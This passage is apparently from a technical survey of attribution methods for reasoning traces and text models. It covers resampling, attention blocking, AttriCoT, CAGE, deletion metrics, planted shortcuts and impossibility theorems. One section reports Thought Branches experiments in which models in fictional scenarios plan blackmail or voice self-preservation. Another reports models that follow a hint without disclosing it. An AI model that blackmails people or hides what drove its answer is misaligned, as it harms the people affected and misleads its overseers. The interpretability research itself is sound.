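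But distance could also inflate the correlations. If sentences affect nearby sentences more than distant ones, the scores from two methods that both detect this will correlate somewhat, even if they differ on which nearby sentence matters. Comparing only pairs of sentences that are equally far apart would remove this effect.

These figures are too low for one method to confirm another's result on a particular sentence, so they don't show convergence in that sense. They do support the weaker claim that all three methods partly measure the same thing.

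### The base-16 problem

The main example in *Thought Anchors* is a model's reasoning trace on how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each would give 20, but the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model calculates 20 bits in sentence 8. It proposes checking for a leading zero in sentence 12 and converting the number to decimal in sentence 13. It works out the decimal value, 419,430, by sentence 32 and gets 19 bits in sentence 41. It then points out the conflict, repeats the calculations and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros explain the difference.

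Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. Expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply. The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other continuations. The two that proposed converting the whole number led to the right answer, while the other three, such as "Let me think about the conversion process", led to wrong answers. Attention weights and blocking could not have revealed this, because both use only the finished trace and not what else the model might have written.

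The receiver heads divided the trace into stages. They gave the most attention to sentences that start a calculation or state a main result, and the researchers used these to mark where stages begin and end:

- sentences 13–19 set up the conversion to decimal
- sentences 20–33 carry it out
- sentences 34–41 work out the number of bits
- sentences 42–45 note the conflict with the earlier answer
- sentences 46–62 check both calculations.

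An importance score for the final answer does not show such a structure, since a stage can organise the text without changing the answer.

Blocking revealed links between particular sentences. Blocking sentence 12, which questions the 20-bit answer, strongly affected sentence 43, which gives 19 bits. Blocking sentence 43 affected sentence 65, which asks why the answers differ, and blocking sentence 12 also affected the explanation in sentence 66. Other links connected the decimal value in sentence 32 with the later decision to check it and the conclusion that it was correct. Receiver-head scores average over all later sentences, so they cannot show these links, and resampling mixes direct links with indirect ones.

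Bogdan and colleagues' interpretation of these results is plausible, but other readings are possible. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so hiding the first mention may simply make the words of the second less predictable. The explanation in sentence 66 also doesn't resolve the question, since the model returns to 20 bits in sentence 68 and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. A better test would be to remove the remark about leading zeros from sentence 12, let the model continue and count how often the explanation still appears.

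### Unnatural edits and returning ideas

Blocking creates an input unlike anything in training, because a sentence is present in the text but no later token can attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's response to such an input may distort the scores.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that how natural an edit is can greatly change its effect. The team used fictional scenarios in which models may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces hardly changed the outcome on average. The effects were much larger when the model itself had produced the sentence at that point in the trace, and some of these sentences eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing completely.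 This experiment added text instead of hiding it, but it gives a reason to distrust small effects measured with unnatural edits.

Resampling avoids that problem but can understate an idea's importance. If the model replaces sentence 13 with something else but still proposes the decimal conversion two sentences later, sentence 13 will seem less important than the idea it contains. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

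In the blackmail scenario, ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for all types of sentence, but with the new measure, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect on the decision. However, selecting continuations by what they contain later can introduce a bias. Continuations that never return to an idea may also differ in other ways, such as being shorter, and this could account for part of the measured effect.

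Some influences build up over many sentences and have no single anchor. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 reasoning traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. A search for the few most important sentences would miss this kind of gradual influence.

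### Removing steps from the text

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, look for links within a finished trace by deleting parts of it. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the response into units, mostly sentences or paragraphs. It removes one unit at a time and computes how likely the model would be to write each later unit as it stands. A linear surrogate model then describes the results for each later unit $y_t$:

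$$\text{average } \log P(y_t) \approx c_t + \sum_{i<t} \beta_{it}\, z_i$$

The average is over the tokens of $y_t$. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $c_t$ is a constant, and $\beta_{it}$ is the strength of the link from unit $i$ to unit $t$. One run gives the probabilities of all later units, so finding every link among 100 units takes 101 runs. AttriCoT is much faster than resampling because the model doesn't have to generate new text.

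In the default version, the regression has as many unknowns as distinct measurements, so it just reproduces the leave-one-out scores. Each $\beta_{it}$ equals the drop in log-probability when unit $i$ is removed. An extended version also removes pairs of units and needs twice as many runs, but this changed the test results by at most about 1 per cent.

Leave-one-out and blocking both have difficulty with repeated information. By sentence 63 of the base-16 trace, the value 419,430 has appeared in eight earlier sentences, so deleting or blocking any one of them should make little difference.

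Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a method from *Thought Anchors* on four reasoning models and five datasets. They tested faithfulness by removing the top-ranked units and measuring how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. AttriCoT scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and its lead on school mathematics ranged from 3 to 19 per cent. The *Thought Anchors* method was slightly ahead for one model on logic puzzles.

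This result does not show that deletion is more faithful than blocking, because the version of the older method tested here also deleted units from the text. It differed from AttriCoT mainly in using KL divergence, which put it at a disadvantage. AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity that the test measures, whereas KL divergence is also high for a unit whose removal makes the later text more likely. Wei and colleagues tried a fast form of blocking, which hides a unit in a single layer and skips most of the layers after it. It scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT, but blocking in every layer could give different results.

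AttriCoT's scores also show patterns across whole traces. Links weaken quickly over the first few steps and more slowly after that. The prompt's influence is strongest at the start, declines, and rises again in the middle or later part of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model is checking its answer against the question at that point, and they plan to test this.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used gradients, which none of the methods above use, to decide which reasoning steps to try removing. They measured how strongly the probabilities of each step's tokens respond to small changes in the vectors of earlier steps, and followed the strongest links back from the end of the reasoning. They then tried removing the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. A step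 stayed out if the model still gave the right answer at least four times in five and the shortened text was still a plausible continuation of the prompt.

Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, 18 to 31 per cent of the steps remained when gradients set the order of removal. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them, 31 to 43 per cent remained, and with a random order 22 to 33 per cent. The gradients improved on a random order by only a few percentage points, and in one of the ten comparisons the random order did better. Most of the reduction came from testing each removal. The remaining steps are enough to produce the right answer, though a different set might also be enough.

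The poor result for Gemini fits what Du and colleagues found when they asked language models to identify the steps that changed an answer. Even the best model did far worse than measurement noise would explain, so reading a trace is a poor substitute for testing it.

### From the answer back to the prompt

A user may want to know which sentences of the prompt led to the final answer, and the influence may have passed through many reasoning steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that common ways of attributing an answer to the prompt discard any credit that falls on text the model has written. Their method, CAGE, passes this credit on instead. It has three steps:

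1. For each generated sentence, use an existing method, such as deletion or Integrated Gradients, to score all earlier sentences in the prompt and the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the scores along every path from the answer back to the prompt, and add up the products for each prompt sentence.

In the earlier example, a model repeats a person's year of birth from the prompt and then states their age. Suppose the first prompt sentence gives the year of birth and the second gives the current year. The model's sentence repeating the year of birth has scores of 0.9 for the first prompt sentence and 0.1 for the second. Its sentence stating the age has scores of 0.1 for the first prompt sentence, 0.4 for the second and 0.5 for the model's own earlier sentence. CAGE gives the year of birth a total of $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 =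 0.55$ and the current year $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. With direct scores alone, the current year would have looked four times as important as the year of birth.

If $A_{ij}$ is the score that sentence $j$ receives for sentence $i$, all the totals come from one formula:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The powers of $A$ cover paths of one, two, three and more links. The sum ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. This resembles attention rollout, with sentences in place of layers.

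Like rollout, CAGE relies on strong assumptions. Because the scores for each sentence must add up to 1, the prompt always gets full credit for the answer, even if the answer came from the model's training. Dropping negative scores hides sentences that counted against the answer. Multiplying scores also assumes that a sentence passes on everything it contains. If the model's own sentence had also mentioned the person's birthplace, the part of the prompt that names the birthplace would get credit for the age.

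Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In deletion tests on the prompt sentences, CAGE did better than the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11 to 16 per cent depending on the dataset.

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 40 per cent, comes from another test. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and checked whether each original sentence received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But a model does not have to rely equally on every sentence of a problem, so this test measures agreement with what people expect more than faithfulness.

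CAGE was also tested without its restrictions on the scores. Allowing negative scores or totals other than 1 could make the scores grow out of control as they passed through the reasoning. In tests on 100 examples, the full version was usually the most faithful, though with one underlying method it did slightly worse than a version that skipped rescaling the scores to total 1.

CAGE calculates a total effect from direct links, while resampling measures a total effect by letting the model write new text.

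## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

The deletion tests that favoured CAGE and AttriCoT assume that if a sentence influenced an answer, removing it should change the answer. Comparing an explanation with the words a person would pick assumes instead that the model works as a person does, which is not always true. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64 per cent of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would assign little importance to the question, and a human judge would probably mark it as wrong.

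### Perturbation curves

Let $f(x)$ be the probability a model assigns to its answer on a text $x$ of $L$ words. A tester removes the words in the order a method ranks them, highest first, and plots the probability after each removal to get a perturbation curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better.

Comprehensiveness is the average drop along this curve. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write it as

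$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } l \text{ words})\big]$$

Sufficiency starts from an empty text and adds words from the top down:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(\text{the top } l \text{ words alone})\big]$$

A good ranking has a high $\kappa$ and a low $\sigma$.

Suppose a classifier gives the soup review a 0.95 probability of being positive with both adjectives present, 0.90 with one and 0.50 with neither, and the nouns make no difference. Ranking A is "wonderful", "delightful", "soup", "waiter". Ranking B is "soup", "wonderful", "waiter", "delightful". Removing or adding only these four words gives the following probabilities:

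| Words removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, removing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B, removing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| A, adding | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| B, adding | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Ranking A has a comprehensiveness of $0.95 - 0.67 = 0.28$ and a sufficiency of $0.95 - 0.85 = 0.10$. Ranking B has 0.11 and 0.20, so A does better on both measures. A test that stopped after one removal would barely distinguish them, because either adjective can substitute for the other.

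The details vary between studies. Walker and Ewetz overwrite sentences with end-of-sequence tokens instead of deleting them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over texts that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of their tokens. Such choices can affect the results. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one metric often came last on another.

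### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

For a generated answer $Y$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues test AT2 with two other measures. The top-k drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring pieces of the input $X$ at once:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

If the answer's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its log-probability drops by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. This measure checks only the top of the ranking.

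The linear datamodeling score checks all the scores together. The tester removes random selections of pieces and records the answer's probability each time. The method's prediction for each trial is the sum of the scores of the pieces that remain:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v^{(j)})\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the score of piece $i$, $v_i^{(j)}$ is 1 if trial $j$ keeps that piece and 0 otherwise, $f(v^{(j)})$ is the measured probability, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Suppose three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and four trials keep only the first sentence, the last two, the first two, and only the last. Adding the kept scores gives predictions of 3, 1, 4 and 0. If the measured probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, they rank the trials in the same order as the predictions, so the LDS is 1.

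This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the result. Infidelity is stricter. It is the squared difference between the predicted and measured change in the model's output, averaged over many perturbations, so a method must also get the sizes of the scores right.

### The circularity objection

All these tests measure importance by what happens when words are removed, as leave-one-out does. Ju and colleagues object that such a test only measures how similar two attribution methods are. A test that deletes just one word is leave-one-out. Zhou and Shah prove a version of this point by showing that no ranking can beat leave-one-out at finding the single word whose deletion changes the decision, or at ordering words by the effect of deleting each one.

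To show that the objection matters in practice, Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out with two other methods on film reviews classified by BERT. Marg averages over replacements that BERT suggests, and HEDGE scores a phrase by putting padding tokens in place of the other words. They then varied how the test itself changed the text (higher is better):

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
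|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it, so researchers could make any of the three look best by choosing the test. Still, leave-one-out beat HEDGE whether the test deleted or replaced words, and only the padding test, which Ju and colleagues designed to favour HEDGE, reversed that order.

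One reply is to accept the circularity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a piece of text as influential if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. Under that definition, a deletion test compares an estimate that takes little compute with the quantity it is meant to estimate. This reply works for AT2, but anyone who relies on it cannot claim to have found importance in a wider sense, such as the route the information took through the model.

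Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts a metric would not search for the ranking of words that scores best on it. Their program builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences classified by RoBERTa, they scored each method by its comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency. The search scored 0.720, LIME 0.649, SHAP 0.578, Integrated Gradients 0.481 and leave-one-out 0.469. The search also did well on average on metrics it had not optimised and was competitive on tests with known answers, so it had not merely exploited a quirk of the metric it optimised.

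These figures also qualify the objection, because Integrated Gradients deletes nothing yet slightly outscored leave-one-out on a deletion test. The test removes many words in sequence, and methods that remove several words at once did best. Deletion tests therefore favour methods that delete words in a similar way to the test, rather than all methods that delete words.

Zhou and Shah add that one can always invent a metric that ranks a given method first, for instance by measuring the distance from that method's own output. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by how useful they are in other tasks.

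### Unnatural inputs

Unnatural inputs can distort these tests just as they distort explanations based on deletion. If a sufficiency test keeps five scattered tokens of a 100-token review and the probability drops sharply, the cause may be that the remaining text is strange, not that important words are missing. In a deletion test, a ranking can look good simply because removing its top tokens quickly makes the text unnatural.

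One remedy is remove-and-retrain, which Sarpong and Commey describe. Researchers mask the top-ranked features throughout the training data, train a new model on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. Because the new model was trained on masked inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a loss of accuracy. But each point on the curve requires a full training run, and the test measures what the new model can learn rather than what the old one relied on. For example, if researchers mask one of two telling adjectives in every soup review, the new model can learn to use the other.

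*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a tolerance, and the model must have seen such interventions in training. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition because people want to know about larger changes than a gradient covers, and perturbation methods fail the second. A developer can meet the second condition by training the model with masked contexts, but that does not help anyone explaining an existing model.

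### Controlling how much text remains

Another approach softens the perturbation. Zhao and Shan proposed treating each token's score as a probability, so that a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its vector in 90 per cent of the trials and has it set to zero in the rest. The test measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from those on the full text:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

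$D_0$ is the distance when every vector is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when each token is kept with a probability equal to its score, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when each token is removed with that probability. Higher is better for both measures.

Huang and Chan (January 2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that gives high scores to words across the board keeps more of the text, and can do well on the soft sufficiency metric for that reason alone. On film reviews with a Llama model, the metric ranked random scores above every established method they tried. Random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

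Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Two tokens with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 have an average of 0.4. Raising both scores to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.8 and 0.4, which average to a target of 0.6. The ranking stays the same, and every method adjusted to this target keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 targets between 0.05 and 0.95, drew 15 random samples for each and computed the area under the resulting curve.

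They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two decoder-only models, which write from left to right, on three classification datasets and two of open-ended text. They compared their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a softened form of attention, with seven existing methods and random scores. For sufficiency, no method dominated, and random scores came last on both models, as they should. For comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM came first on both, with averages of 0.919 and 0.520, and DeepLIFT came second, with 0.887 and 0.517.

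The comprehensiveness results are less convincing than the ranking suggests. Random scores beat three real methods, including attention, on one model, and beat two and tied with Integrated Gradients on the other. Grad-ELLM's larger lead comes from a single dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Without that dataset, its average on that model is about 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for both attention and value zeroing (which sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures the change). Huang and Chan also used Grad-ELLM's results on these same measures to choose how many layers it should use.

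The experiment's most useful finding may be that the methods outperformed random scores only when more than half of the text was likely to remain. The experiment can't show whether this is because the models need that much context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

A second version of the test reuses the attention weights from the original run. This prevents the shift of attention that made "popular" look so influential in the three-word classifier, so the test mostly measures the loss of the token's own content. In this version, several gradient methods consistently beat raw attention. Both versions still set vectors to zero, which never happens with natural text.

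### Planted features

Researchers who already know what a model relies on can test an explanation without having to decide what a deletion means. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) creates this situation by adding examples to a dataset, with invented tokens inserted and labels set to match them. In the simplest case, one token meant a negative label and another a positive one. In a harder case, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

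They then checked that the trained model used the clue. It labelled nearly 100 per cent of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while a model trained on the original data got 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. No other word could have helped, so a faithful method should put the planted tokens at the top. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method placed there on short film reviews:

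| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

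The simplest method was the best for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. As in the grammar test by Arras and colleagues, the ranking of methods depended on the model, so a method that passes on one model needs to be tested again on another. A method that finds an easy clue may also miss a harder one. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM, but on long reviews it found only 35 per cent of the tokens when the clue worked only in combination with another token.

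The method is limited because each result comes from a single training run of a classifier and the clues are particular words. A model that relies on the structure of a sentence or on how much two passages overlap would need a different test. Planted features are most useful when a developer suspects a specific kind of shortcut and wants to know which tool would reveal it.

### Randomised models and similar texts

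A much weaker requirement is that an explanation should depend on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues, whose tests Sarpong and Commey summarise, replace a trained model's weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes. In a second test, they train a model on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a method for image networks that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed the first test because its pictures depended too little on what the network had learned.

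Passing these tests does little to prove that an explanation is right. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did, even though they would not explain anything.

Other researchers make small changes to the text and expect the explanation to stay the same. In one such study, which Ju and colleagues discuss, changing fewer than 10 per cent of the words on average reduced the rank correlation between explanations by more than 20 per cent. The researchers concluded that LIME and Integrated Gradients are fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change. With only two possible labels, even a model that guessed at random would often repeat its answer.

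### Attributions as a training signal

If an attribution captures something real about how a model translates, it might help another model learn to do so. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, tested this on four language pairs with 200,000 samples. They computed attributions with an existing translation model, kept only the strongest link in each row of the map and multiplied a new model's attention scores by the resulting table of ones and zeros, both in training and in testing. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation (higher is better). For comparison, they also built tables that link words of the same part of speech:

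| Languages | No signal | Gradient length | Attention | Value zeroing | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 28.79 | 30.02 | 40.00 | 39.95 | 43.46 |
| Spanish to Italian | 29.05 | 29.07 | 36.74 | 38.40 | 40.57 |
| German to English | 16.85 | 16.74 | 22.41 | 23.69 | 21.05 |
| English to Danish | 13.93 | 15.43 | 38.67 | 26.35 | 21.94 |

Among the three attribution methods, attention and value zeroing helped most, and gradients hardly helped. This doesn't show that attention is the most faithful of the three, because a signal can be useful without being a faithful explanation. The part-of-speech tables gave the best results for two of the four language pairs, even though they describe grammar and contain no information about any model's reasoning.

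The design is also a problem because the new model received the attributions during testing as well as training. The attributions relate the source text to the words of its translation, so some of the improvement may come from hints about the correct answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues see the gains as a sign that attributions contain valuable cues for matching words between languages. The results support this claim better than the stronger claim that the attributions are faithful.

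### When agreement is evidence

There is no single reliable test of an explanation. Running several tools and trusting the results they agree on helps more when the tools tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that two tools each pick the wrong word as the most important in 30 per cent of 20-word texts. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 words, both tools pick the right word in 49 per cent of texts and the same wrong word in only 0.5 per cent, so when they agree they are wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If a shared flaw causes every error, they always agree and are still wrong 30 per cent of the time.

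The planted-token test contains a case of the second kind. On BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical scores on all nine combinations of dataset and clue, and both usually missed the single planted token. A likely reason is that BERT normalises the word vectors as soon as it reads them. Shrinking all the vectors by the same factor then leaves the output unchanged and steepens every slope by a common factor. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes along the line to zero, which multiplies every word's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged, so its extra computation adds no new evidence.

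Some tools agree for purely mathematical reasons. Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which one method turns into another. For example, Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values when it uses every possible subset of features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* shows that attribution methods can agree with each other and still fail to identify which way a feature pushes the output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave the same result for a linear classifier that reads a model's internal features. The researchers changed the strength of each of 116 features and measured the effect. The methods' scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's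 own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

Tools that look very different can also miss the same thing. Leave-one-out and the gradient both give the adjectives in the soup review scores near zero, but their agreement is weak evidence that neither adjective matters.

Agreement between two methods is more informative when they are likely to make different errors. LIME can go wrong because its altered texts are strange, while a gradient can go wrong because it reflects only the effect of tiny changes. When both pick the same word, neither weakness easily explains the result. On BERT, each method found the single planted token in at least 98 per cent of short reviews.

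### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some failures occur no matter how good the test or the tool is. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. They asked whether a user who sees only the scores can tell how the output would respond to a change in one feature near the actual input.

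Two models can have the same attribution score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each model has a single input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and its output is also 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Completeness then requires a score of 1. One model's output could rise steadily from 0 to 1, while the other's could rise to 1.5 halfway and then fall back to 1. Increasing the input slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but their scores are the same because the score also depends on the output at the baseline.

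The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any rule for deciding between two kinds of local behaviour from the scores alone, for example whether the output rises or falls. Its specificity is the rate at which it correctly recognises the first kind, and its sensitivity the rate for the second, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

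Tossing a coin achieves equality. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, and ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The experiments did not include text. The theorem as stated assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with enough distinct values.

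Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that certain properties of attribution methods do not let a user infer a model's local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no method can have a few reasonable properties at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the properties in question. The theorem doesn't undermine their scores as a way of dividing up the difference from the baseline. It also doesn't apply to linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

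One can also still test the model directly by running it on changed inputs. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 per cent sensitivity whether a 5 per cent change in ten features moves the output by more than 1 per cent, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The question is often simpler for text. Testing the effect of removing a particular sentence takes two runs, one with the sentence and one without.

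*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore see the top-ranked feature change even if each month's explanation were correct.

### Do highlighted words help people predict a model?

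An explanation might be imperfect by all these measures and still help people anticipate what a model will do. To test this directly, researchers can show one group of people some inputs and outputs with highlighted words, show another group the same examples without highlights, and ask both to predict the model's answers to new or altered texts. These test texts should have no highlights, because highlights could give away the answer, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

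Such evidence is scarce. Sarpong and Commey report that most evaluations of attribution involve no people, and that studies with experts doing real work are rare, although these are often the most relevant to decisions. Such studies are expensive, and with few participants they can easily miss a real benefit. Many text benchmarks instead compare highlights with words that people have marked as evidence. This comparison measures plausibility and doesn't show whether the highlights help anyone predict the model better. Methods that do well on deletion tests often do badly on it.

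In an example from Bastings and colleagues, attribution methods disagreed about the name Eastwood in a film review. The length of the gradient gave the name the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. Readers who saw scores from different methods could reasonably disagree about what the model would do if the review named another actor. Changing the name and running the model again would show whose prediction was right.

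## Which tools suit which access, budget and purpose?

Anyone who can use a model can change an actor's name in a review and compare the answers. Most of the other tools need the model's weights, or at least its log-probabilities. The table compares the tools for an input of $n$ parts. "Ordinary" memory means about as much as the model needs to write an answer.

| Tool | Access | Runs | Memory | Signed scores | Causal standing | Typical failure |
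|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map, rollout | Weights | 1 forward | Grows with the square of the text's length | No | None: records an intermediate step | High scores for attention sinks |
| Gradient times input, AttnLRP | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Intermediate results of every layer | Yes | An estimate or a division of credit | Scores near zero on a plateau |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 of each | As above | Yes | Divides the difference from a baseline | Scores change with the baseline |
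| Attention times gradient | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Both of the above | Often positive only | An estimate | Hides which factor produced the score |
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | $n + 1$ forward | Ordinary | Yes | Measured effect of one removal | Scores near zero for repeated evidence |
| ContextCite, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Log-probabilities | Often 32 or more forward | Ordinary | Yes | Measured effects, summarised by a sum | Poor fit when parts overlap or work jointly |
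| Comparing sampled answers | Text only | Dozens of answers per change | Ordinary | No | Measured effect of a new wording | Misses small effects |
| Blocking attention | Weights | 1 forward per block | Ordinary | Yes | Measured effect of closing a route | Internal states unlike any in training |

Access to log-probabilities is not always enough for methods that require them. ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed statement, but some interfaces return log-probabilities only for text the model has just generated. Through such an interface, a user can study one-word answers but not whole sentences.

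### Runs and memory

Ablation takes many runs, but each one is quick. Chlenski and colleagues deleted each sentence in turn from 3,270 prompts with yes/no questions. On one graphics card, a benchmark of this kind took two to four hours for four small models, or roughly ten runs a second. The prompts averaged about eight sentences and 146 words. Deleting each word in turn would have taken about 16 times as many runs, so they tested a sample of 10,000 words. With a long document, a program can save about half the work by reusing its results for the text before each deleted sentence.

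Gradients need fewer runs but more memory. When a model is only generating text, it can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation needs results from every layer. To save memory, software can store only some of these results and recompute the rest, which takes roughly one more forward run.

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Interpreto* that an attribution typically requires 10 to 100 forward runs or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds. Integrated Gradients may require more than 20, since Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed to compute gradients at 20 or more points.

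Speed is easier to compare than quality. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) found that attention rollout was much faster than Integrated Gradients or SHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, but rated Integrated Gradients the most faithful. The study counted highlighted words as faithful if they plausibly influenced the prediction, which means the rating measures plausibility.

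### Why attention weights are not free

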